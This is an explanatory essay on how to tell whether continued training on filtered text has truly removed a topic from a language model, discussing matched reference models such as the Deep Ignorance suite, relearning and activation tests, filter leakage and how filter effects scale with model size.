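# Reference baselines for genuine ignorance: judging whether continued training has removed a topic from a language model

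## Removed, suppressed or never learned

A large language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining. During this long first stage, it processes billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the network, to predict each next token better. The network doesn't store each fact in a separate place. Text about beekeeping changes many of the same weights as text about tax law, so a developer who later wants to remove the model's knowledge of beekeeping has no entry to delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, list privacy, copyright and safety among the usual motives for removing knowledge from a trained model.

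The clean way to keep a topic out of a model is to delete the documents about it and train a new model from scratch, which those documents cannot have influenced. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for text on dual-use biology with models of 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest models, this is often prohibitively expensive, as Bogen and colleagues point out. The expense also extends beyond pretraining. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) notes that after every change to the pretraining text, researchers must repeat all the later training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) before they can measure the effect.

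Researchers therefore often take a shorter route called filtered continuation, in which they train an existing model further on text that lacks the topic, in the hope that the knowledge fades. They start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Some open model families, including Pythia, LLM360 and OLMo, come with many intermediate checkpoints, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about every 20 billion tokens. The release described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) includes checkpoints from every major training stage, the data mixtures and the code. Filtered continuation is related to continued pretraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes as further training on text from one domain, typically with a full shift to that domain. In filtered continuation, the text stays about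 as broad as before but excludes one subject.

Continued training can save a lot of compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined how text about AI behaviour in the training data shapes a model's own behaviour. The intervention made latest in training used 1 billion extra tokens, about 1 percent of base training. In models without later assistant training, text inserted late had a larger effect than text inserted throughout. But these interventions added material, and it isn't obvious that continued training can remove a topic as quickly, or at all.

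*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this experiment. Researchers take an intermediate checkpoint and its optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights), alter the documents that the original run used next, and repeat that stretch of training. They then compare the resulting "counterfactual" checkpoint with the original one, which isolates the effect of the altered documents but not of anything the model learned earlier. This makes it difficult to produce ignorance through filtered continuation, because the starting checkpoint already contains what the model learned about bees in pretraining.

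### Two models that fail the same question

Suppose we ask two models what beekeepers call the sticky resin that bees use to seal gaps in the hive. The right answer is "propolis", but both models answer "wax". Model A learned about beekeeping in pretraining and then went through filtered continuation, while model B never saw any text on beekeeping. We then train both briefly on geography quiz questions that are worded in the same style and don't mention bees. Afterwards, model A answers "propolis" and model B still answers "wax". The geography questions could not have taught model A the word, so its weights must still have held it after the filtered continuation.

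Model A underwent *suppression*, in which the weights still store the knowledge but ordinary answers do not express it. *Removal* means that the weights no longer store the knowledge, so the model behaves like one that never had it, even under further training. Model B is a *reference model*, which never learned the topic and so serves as the standard of ignorance.

*BLUR* (2025) tested models after deliberate unlearning and found that further training on text with little relevance to the lost subject brought back some answers, while closely related text brought back more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence form helped recovery more than a shared topic, so the wording of the quiz also matters.

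Suppressed knowledge can even return without anyone trying to recover it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on two sets of invented biographies until it recalled every fact. They then trained it on biographies of new people, whose details overlapped with only one of the two sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, then partly recovered before slowly declining, even though training continued on the same new biographies and the old ones never reappeared. Someone who tested the model when recall was lowest would have concluded that it didn't know those facts.

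Palit and colleagues identified the mechanism in a simplified memory network, then checked it in transformers. Early in the further training, the internal representations of all the old facts shift in the same direction. This biases the output towards the new answers but leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift reverses and the old facts become readable again. The slow decline comes instead from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and destroy knowledge. Further training on other text can therefore both suppress and remove knowledge in the same run, at different speeds.

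How much of either to expect from filtered continuation is unclear. Its text resembles the original pretraining text in nearly everything except the topic, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that forgetting comes from drift on the pretraining distribution, and that including pretraining data in the further training greatly reduces it. If that holds here, filtered continuation may erase rather little. (Most of those experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters, so the conclusion may not carry over to large ones.)

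### The standard of ignorance

The standard that removal has to meet is a counterfactual: the model that the same recipe would have produced if the topic had been missing from the start. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, put this formally for the case where the thing to delete is a definite set of documents. Call the whole training set *D*, the documents to delete the forget set *F*, and everything else the retain set *R*. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so training on *R* yields a probability distribution over possible models and not one particular model. Write Θ′ for the model after the intervention, Θ_R for a model trained on *R* alone, and 𝓛 for the distribution each comes from. Deletion is exact if the two distributions are equal. It is approximate if the distance between them stays within a chosen tolerance τ:

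Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

The distance can be between weights or between behaviours. In practice, researchers usually have one or a few draws from the second distribution. A *matched reference* is such a draw. It has the same architecture and training recipe as the tested model, and the same training data except for the topic.

A topic is less clearly defined than a set of documents. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which might cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them or talk about the film versions, so somebody has to decide what to include. Even a model trained without the chosen documents may still know something about the topic. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model might produce images that resemble Spiderman even if every copyrighted picture of him were removed from its training data, because models generalise beyond that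 data. Similarly, a model that never had a beekeeping manual may have learned the word "propolis" from a list of cosmetic ingredients.

A low score alone is therefore poor evidence that training has removed a topic. The reference model rarely scores zero, and scoring below it is not a better result. A model that refuses every question about bees gets none right, whereas a model that never learned about bees would sometimes guess correctly. Yoon and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks that treat lower scores as better. A model may also fail because the intervention damaged it generally, or because it lost the ability to perform the task but kept the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), for example, brief training on half of the old facts brought accuracy on the other half back to 96 percent.

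The size of a drop in accuracy also means little without a reference. Suppose accuracy on beekeeping questions drops from 60 to 40 percent. If a matched reference scores 25 percent, the drop covers 20 of the 35 points between the original model and ignorance, a *removal share* of 57 percent. But if the researcher picks a reference that scores 40 percent because its training data included some beekeeping, the same drop in the same model counts as complete removal.

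### Answers, relearning and activations

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to compare a model with a reference. The most direct is the model's answers, scored either as right or wrong or by *loss*. Loss in nats is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct text, so a higher loss means less knowledge. Suppose the original model gives "propolis" a probability of 0.6, for a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.5 nats. After filtered continuation, the tested model gives the word a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9 nats, and a matched reference gives it 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 nats. If the tested model and the reference both give some other word a higher probability, both answer wrongly and their accuracy is the same. Their losses still differ by 3 nats, which means that the tested model gives the right word 20 times the probability that the reference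 does.

For longer texts, researchers usually average the loss over the tokens. By the conversion in *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025), an average of 2 nats corresponds to choosing at random among about seven tokens at each step. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured medical knowledge by the loss on the correct answer, because the accuracy of small models can stay near chance even where their knowledge differs. Loss above the reference's level, however, indicates distortion rather than greater ignorance, and this distortion makes the model less like the reference. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found that two common unlearning methods raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above that of a model that had never learned them.

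A *relearning test* trains the model briefly on the topic, or on related text, and measures how fast the knowledge appears. If it appears much faster than in the reference, that suggests suppression. The evidence is clearest when the training text doesn't contain the answer. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, for example, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) recovered the name Hermione Granger by training on passages that never mention her. But speed depends on more than stored knowledge, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

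The third kind of evidence comes from internal activations, the intermediate values that the network computes while producing an answer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read answers from these values. In one case they recovered the correct year, 2005, from three models whose outputs gave 2004, 2001 and 2000. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copied activations from the tested model into the original one and measured how much the original's predictions worsened, on a scale from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (erased to the level of a model trained without the data).

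### What a reference model needs

A matched reference for a large model is usually too expensive to train. Researchers instead use small filtered models, models or checkpoints from before the topic appeared, models retrained without a handful of invented facts, or the score that blind guessing would give. How far any of these can be trusted depends on four properties.

1. No exposure to the topic. This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because the text that survives a filter can still teach the subject, as Glarou and Jaggi point out. A reference with some knowledge of the topic sets the bar for removal too low, and a suppressed model may clear it.

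2. Equal general ability. A reference that is more capable overall than the tested model will tend to guess more answers correctly and to pick up the topic faster in a relearning test, and next to it a suppressed model can look clean. A weaker reference tends to err the other way, so that real removal looks incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the same architecture and the same number of training tokens as the unfiltered one for comparison.

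3. Equal familiarity with the test format. A score near chance on a multiple-choice test can mean ignorance of bees, or just inexperience with multiple-choice tests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared models with the checkpoints they started from, and gave the base models among them a few example questions solely to teach the format.

4. Known variation between training runs. Two models trained by the same recipe on the same data still differ. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt their references, which were small open models, the loss on individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, and in the noisiest model family the figure was 2.92. On a single fact, then, a gap of half a nat between a tested model and one reference run may be nothing but the luck of the draw.

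## Models trained from scratch on filtered data

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance* are the closest to a matched reference at a useful size. The researchers trained the same model with and without text on dual-use biology to test whether a model never trained on the topic would be hard to misuse, even after its weights became public.

### Building a matched reference

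The unfiltered model has 6.9 billion parameters and the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an older open model. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained it on about 500 billion tokens of English web text (some 410 million documents). They then annealed it on 50 billion tokens, half from new web pages and half from material such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and worked question-and-answer tasks. Annealing is a shorter stage in which developers reset the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and train on better text. They used more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would know some dual-use biology, since otherwise a filter would make no visible difference. They trained it until it correctly answered half the questions on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of this knowledge.

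The definition of the topic started from 24,453 papers collected for WMDP-Bio as examples of knowledge to remove, and 66,360 general biology papers as examples of knowledge to keep. Some of the papers in the first group were sources for the test questions, so the filter targets the same literature as the test. This is convenient, but the resulting ignorance is tailored to WMDP-Bio. A broader definition of dangerous biology would require a different filter and a different reference.

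The first filter is a keyword blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open language model, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers on the topic and, in a second pass, removed those unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also removed terms common in general biology, leaving 6,178. The filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents.

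Many flagged documents are harmless, so a second filter can recheck them. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text is on the topic. The original papers were all in scientific prose, unlike most of the web, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that Llama had labelled. They also set a very low threshold of 0.0105, so the classifier discarded a flagged document if any part of it had an estimated probability of about 1 percent or more of being on the topic. Adding the classifier reduced the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96 percent.

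The two main filtered models differ only in annealing. For the "strong filter" model, O'Brien and colleagues used the blocklist alone throughout. For the "weak filter" model, they used the blocklist alone in pretraining and added the classifier in annealing. They filled the gap in the weak filter's annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. This matters for a reference because a model trained on less scientific text would do worse on biology questions for reasons that have little to do with the filtered topic.

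Filtering also leaves less text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models on 550 billion tokens each, with all other settings the same, so the filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text in place of the removed text about viruses. Filtering removed less than a tenth of the documents, so this repetition probably makes little difference. It would matter more for a topic that takes up a large part of the corpus.

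A filter that removes texts about viruses may also remove multiple-choice questions about viruses, so a model trained on the filtered data could score lower because it has had less practice with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 further multiple-choice items, after running the blocklist over them. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model's low score doesn't come from unfamiliarity with the format.

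The suite has only one model per combination of filters, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs with the same recipe. A difference of a point or two between a tested model and one of these references could be chance.

### The price, and what the release contains

A common estimate of training compute is 6 operations per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because their software recomputed some intermediate values to save memory. One run therefore took

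8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ parameters) × (5.50 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations,

or about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. All the pretraining runs together came under a compute contract of $476,000. The filters were cheap by comparison. Even with the classifier in both stages, they added 0.83 percent to the compute of a single run, and about half of that went into generating synthetic documents. But O'Brien and colleagues started with labelled papers that somebody else had paid for. The makers of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, so a team with a new topic may find that the examples cost as much as several training runs.

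EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists 18 models in the release. Six went through both stages of training, one without filters and five with different combinations of them. Another four stopped before annealing. These ten are useful here. The other eight can't serve as reference models because they had further treatment that exposed them to the topic or to a distorted version of it. The treatments include circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on the topic, and two of the eight trained on deliberately false biology. The model with the lowest average score on WMDP-Bio is one of these eight, so choosing a reference by lowest score would select an unsuitable model.

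The release also includes 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from annealing, so researchers can compare filtered and unfiltered models at the same point in training. At the time of the model card, EleutherAI was still uploading the optimizer states, which researchers need to resume a run exactly where it stopped. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the filtered pretraining dataset as a precaution.

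The suite lacks a model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered annealing, which would be a filtered continuation, but it has most of the parts needed to make one. A researcher could take the unfiltered checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, anneal it on filtered text, and compare the result with a model trained on filtered text from the start. This would take about a tenth of the compute of a full run.

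These references are much less useful for models outside the suite, because they match only one training recipe. O'Brien and colleagues note that other open models of similar size do better on WMDP-Bio, probably because they trained on far more data. If Llama 3.1 8B were trained further on filtered data and then scored higher than the Deep Ignorance models, some of the difference could come from better general ability and guessing.

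### What gets past the filter

Even within the suite, "never learned" is an approximation, because the blocklist misses some documents on the topic. O'Brien and colleagues measured its recall, the share of documents on the topic that it catches, at about 98 percent. Its precision, the share of caught documents that are on the topic, was 58 percent on a test set of papers and rewritten papers, and 44 percent after they added web pages.

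The 98 percent recall figure is informative only for scientific papers and their rewrites, which resemble the text that supplied the blocklist's keywords. The web pages in the test set came from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not have missed any of them. It is unknown how many relevant forum posts or news stories got through. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They infer that recall was high enough from the filtered models' near-chance scores. That inference is reasonable for a safety measure but a bit circular for a reference, which is supposed to calibrate those same scores.

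Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 documents about beekeeping. A filter with 98 percent recall leaves 2,000 of them, which is plenty to learn the word "propolis" from. And this counts only documents *about* beekeeping. The blocklist requires two terms, so it would also pass a list of cosmetic ingredients that mentions propolis once. (Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents is one response to this.)

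GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, shows how much a model can learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they deliberately removed non-English web pages from its training data. GPT-2 could still translate some French, scoring 11.5 BLEU from French into English and 5 BLEU in the other direction on a standard test. (BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, and the best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5 from French into English at the time.) Surprised, the researchers ran a language detector over the data and found 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, about one part in 4,000. Some of it was inside English pages, for instance where a writer quoted a Canadian politician's post in French and then translated it.

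GPT-2 translated better from French into English than from English into French, which Radford and colleagues attribute to its strong command of English. A model that has learned a few French words can use its English to guess a plausible sentence around them. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of text about insects, wax and plant resins probably needs very little text on beekeeping to answer questions about it, so the harm from beekeeping text that the filter misses depends on what else the model has learned.

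Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that "English" training sets generally contain text in other languages. Even when this text is less than 1 percent of a large corpus, which is within the error rate of good language classifiers, it amounts to hundreds of millions of tokens. How well a model handled another language correlated strongly with how much of that language was in its training data. They conclude that no model pretrained at scale is truly monolingual. Language should be one of the easier things to filter, because a French page looks French throughout, whereas a page with some dual-use biology in it may look like any other page on biology.

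### Widening the filter

Even if the filter finds every document about a topic, the model still learns some of it from documents on neighbouring subjects. The obvious remedy is to remove those documents as well.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering with a model of 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. Their strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into the share of the original training compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

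| Subject of the test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 93% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 110% | 115% |

The strict filter made the model only slightly more ignorant of biology, but reduced its knowledge of neighbouring subjects to what an unfiltered model would learn with a third of the compute. General knowledge improved because the filtered models used the same training budget on less varied text. The few percent left for biology isn't all biological knowledge, because much of the loss on an article about beetles depends on ordinary English, which no filter removes.

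Compared with a reference model trained on data from the strict filter, a tested model could therefore seem to retain biology when it was only better at chemistry. Glarou and Jaggi found a similar side effect with medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of the training corpus for a model of about 1 billion parameters. Relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus, the loss on correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, by 0.44 for biology questions, and hardly at all for general ones.

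Even a filter meant to be narrow removes some harmless text. In random samples of what their filter had removed, O'Brien and colleagues found a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Most of the removed documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were probably false alarms. The effect on general benchmarks was small, and O'Brien and colleagues judged that removing too little is the more common danger. That seems right for a safety measure, but a reference model may also lack knowledge that nobody meant to remove, and general benchmarks with few questions about subjects like oil prices in 2021 won't reveal this. Control questions on subjects near the topic help detect such gaps, because the reference and the unfiltered model should score about the same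 on them.

### Leaving documents in on purpose

Nobody knows how many relevant documents remain in the Deep Ignorance training data, so those models can't show directly what effect each missed document has. Shilov and colleagues built a dataset where they knew the number. They had a language model translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple English children's stories, into Spanish, and made Spanish the topic to remove. The English and Spanish stories together came to about 1.2 billion tokens. Because the researchers knew the language of every story, they could simulate a filter that missed any chosen share of the Spanish ones, then train a 64-million-parameter model on the remaining data.

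With a perfect filter, the loss on Spanish text was high, but it dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories stayed in. A 1% filtering error leaves about 7 million tokens of fluent Spanish in the training data.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the model learns from the stories a method fails to label, which they call leakage. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. They could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match another model's loss. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the training data. Leakage is 1 by definition for filtering, because a filtered model trains on a missed document exactly as it would on any other.

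Leakage can be lower than 1. Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, which keeps the labelled Spanish stories in the training data but lets them update only a small reserved part of the network. The researchers delete that part after training. Unlabelled Spanish stories mostly change the same part. With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled (144 million tokens), the finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of less than 0.01. At a 1 percent error rate, its loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

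Such a model is a poor substitute for the filtered model as a reference, because it has been trained on a great deal of Spanish. In this experiment the Spanish stories also updated the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token and that the rest of the network shares. A separate reference is needed to judge whether deleting the reserved part leaves the model truly ignorant. The method also reduced general ability somewhat. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's loss after 80 percent of its training.

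A model that has hardly seen Spanish gives Spanish words extremely low probabilities, sometimes lower than random guessing would. Its loss on Spanish text is high both because it doesn't know which word is right and because it doesn't expect Spanish words at all. Shilov and colleagues corrected for the second effect before measuring the loss, by fitting one adjustable offset for each token in the vocabulary. If losses are compared without such a correction, a tested model that has kept only the expectation of Spanish words could look as if it remembered more than it does.

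It is unclear how far this carries over to facts, because the models were small and a language is an unusual topic. Almost any Spanish story teaches some Spanish, whereas a missed document about beekeeping teaches only the facts it contains. Missed documents are therefore likely to leave the reference fully informed on some questions and ignorant on others, which an average score hides. The problem probably gets worse with scale. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, where the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents have a similar effect, larger models need more accurate filters to reach the same ignorance.

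The Deep Ignorance suite offers a rougher version of the same experiment at a more realistic size. For one of the models, O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, so the filters removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 30 percent after filtered continuation on a completion test, which scores the probability of each answer separately without showing the options together. Based on the model card's scores, its removal share would be 91 percent with the weakly filtered model as the reference and 53 percent with the strong-filter model. The two shares differ only because the weaker filter let more documents into the reference's training data.

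### Supplying the topic in the prompt

A model that never learned a topic can still use information about it given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote each question from the abstract of a paper on the topic, and the questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The models were given only the question in the closed-book version, and the abstract as well in the open-book version.

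Without the abstract, the filtered models did little better than chance. With it, they came close to the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best answers draw on both the prompt and the weights, which would give the unfiltered model a small advantage. The filtered models may also have had less training on papers of this kind. By contrast, models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer.

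A reference model is ignorant of a topic when the knowledge is missing from its weights. A model ignorant about bees cannot supply the word "propolis" by itself, but it can still find the word in a paragraph about hives. Example questions about bees at the start of a prompt, or a question that half explains the answer, can therefore raise its score. The tested model and the reference need identical prompts, with as little of the topic in them as possible.

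The open-book test catches some failures that a closed-book test would count as ignorance. If a tested model matches the reference without the abstract but scores far below it with the abstract, missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap. The model may have become worse at reading, or the intervention may block the topic wherever it comes up. A good open-book score is much less informative, since a model that still stores the knowledge can read the abstract as well as one that never had it.

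## Small filtered models as stand-ins for large ones

Few teams can afford to train a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters for every topic they want to test. A much cheaper option is to train a model a hundredth of that size without the topic and use its score as the standard of ignorance for a large model. This works only if filtering affects small and large models in the same way. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using filtered and unfiltered models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

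### Medicine at six sizes

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the topic because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They defined it as clinical knowledge, such as symptoms, treatments and diseases, and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early trials with more ordinary web text, even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did badly on medical tests, so filtering would have had little medical ability to remove.

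They compared document filtering with token filtering. Document filtering discards a whole document if a classifier labels it medical. Token filtering removes individual tokens, so it can take a sentence about hepatitis out of an article on genetically modified crops and leave the rest. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in the documents that the document filter flagged, only half the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore leaves quite a lot of medical text in the corpus and discards a lot of other text.

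Token filtering can use either loss masking or token removal. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it replaces each one with a placeholder. Removal gives the better reference model, since a model trained with loss masking has still processed every medical passage in the corpus.

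### Compute-matched loss

Loss on medical text falls as models grow, even if a filter has removed the medicine, because larger models predict ordinary English better. A loss of 3 nats therefore means something different in a small model and a large one. To put all the sizes on one scale, Rathi and Radford converted loss into compute, much as Shilov and colleagues did:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against their training compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which means that loss follows a power law, *L* = *aC*^(−α). Rathi and Radford interpolated between the points.
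2. Train a filtered model with compute *C* and measure its loss on the same text.
3. Find the compute *C*_b at which the unfiltered line reaches that loss.
4. Divide *C* by *C*_b. The result is the slowdown, or how many times more compute the filtered model needed to predict medical text equally well.

Here is the calculation with invented losses on beekeeping text:

| Training compute (operations) | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered compute for the same loss | Slowdown |
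|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.00 | 4.38 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.18 | 3.73 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.52 | 3.18 | 10¹⁹ | 10 |

The largest filtered model has a loss of 3.18, which an unfiltered model reaches with a tenth of the compute, so the slowdown is 10. (The match in the top row lies below the smallest unfiltered run, so it relies on extending the line.)

In the medical experiment, the slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Rathi and Radford trained compute-optimal models, which have the balance of parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for the compute. That balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. By this arithmetic, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and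 the token-filtered one about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million. The second size is well below 61 million, though Rathi and Radford also list a 13-million-parameter configuration that would cover it. Because the unfiltered line may not include that model, the figure of 7,000 may be an extrapolation and is safest read as "thousands".

Models with equal loss can still differ in knowledge, however. The document-filtered model is much better at English than an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, so it can reach the same loss with less medical knowledge. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, make the general point that models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they trained on the same data. As with the Spanish stories, a token-filtered model's loss is also high partly because it assigns a very low probability to any medical word appearing,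 and this probably accounts for some of the 7,000. The leakage measure of Shilov and colleagues, which counts topic tokens instead of compute, avoids part of the problem because it holds the rest of the training data fixed.

Because comparing models by loss favours loss masking, Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models with questions. The document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored near chance on two medical exams, but their written answers differed more. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model named undercooked meat and other food-borne germs, which is wrong in detail but in the right area. The token-filtered model, which was trained with loss masking, named bullying and peer pressure. A document-filtered reference would therefore set an easier standard for removal than a token-filtered one, even though their exam scores hardly differ.

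The slowdown also depends on when filtering starts. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40 percent of the way through training. This suggests that filtered continuation will work poorly, because it usually starts much later.

### Why a score does not carry over to a larger model

In measurements on one topic, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. This follows from how quickly loss falls with compute, *C*. If loss falls with exponent α_b in unfiltered models and a smaller exponent α_f in filtered ones, the slowdown grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − α_f/α_b). In the beekeeping table the exponents are 0.10 and 0.07, so the slowdown doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

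Suppose we want to test a large model trained with 10²¹ operations, whose loss on beekeeping text was 2.00 before filtered continuation. If the trend holds, a filtered model of that size would have a slowdown of 20 and a loss of 2.70. A small reference can mislead us in either direction:

- We might use the small model's raw loss. Against the filtered model trained with 10¹⁹ operations, whose loss is 3.73, a tested model that rose all the way to 2.70 would have a removal share of only 40 percent. Complete removal would look like a failure.
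- We might instead borrow the gap between the smallest filtered and unfiltered models, which is 0.38 nats, and ask whether the large model's loss rose by that much. A model that rose from 2.00 to 2.38 would pass, even though it had covered only 54 percent of the distance to ignorance.

The second mistake is the more dangerous one, because it can pass off suppression as removal. (Activations don't offer a way around this, since networks of different sizes differ in width and depth.)

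Small models also fail hard tests because they lack general ability. When Rathi and Radford tried their medical tests on the smaller models, even the unfiltered ones did too badly to show whether filtering had worked. Shilov and colleagues likewise judged their models too small for WMDP. If the informed model and the ignorant one both guess, the gap between their scores is about zero and the removal share is meaningless. It helps to score the probability a model gives the correct answer instead of its accuracy. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora and found that, at small sizes, such scores predicted which corpus would produce the better large model at least as well as accuracy did.

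The idea that larger models will infer more about a missing topic from the remaining text is mostly conjecture. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend could reverse, with sufficiently capable models learning a subject from the few samples that slip past the filter, but they saw no reversal in their own models. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters. This is compatible with a growing slowdown, because a large filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more about bees than a small filtered model does. In the beekeeping table, the slowdown quadruples while the filtered model's loss falls by more than a nat.

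There is some indirect evidence that knowledge can appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. Models below a critical size memorised almost none of the biographies, but accuracy rose quickly past 60 percent above that size. The critical size was larger when biographies made up less of the mixture. Longer training barely helped models below the critical size. When biographies were a fifth of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to small models' limited capacity, which goes to the web text because learning that reduces loss more.

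If the documents a filter misses are like those biographies, a small reference model might learn nothing from them, while a large one might learn most of what they contain. But the biographies made up at least a tenth of the training text in these experiments, far more than a decent filter lets through, so I would treat this as a reason for caution rather than a forecast.

Gaps between subjects don't always move in the same direction either. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared unfiltered models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. On one corpus, the humanities were 29 percent behind science and engineering at the low end of that range and within 5 percent at the high end. The gap between US and Nigerian English widened over the same range. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough compute, using no quality filter works best,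 so the effect of a filter measured in small models can disappear in large ones.

### Fitting a trend to a small series

One small size may be enough to decide which of two filters leaves a model more ignorant. In the experiments by Magnusson and colleagues, ranking corpora with a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, picked the better of two corpora for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time, and extrapolating from several sizes did no better. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also argues that training data influences models consistently across scale. These results concern general performance, though, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out that few studies have examined when such conclusions transfer. (It found that very low learning rates in the small runs help.)

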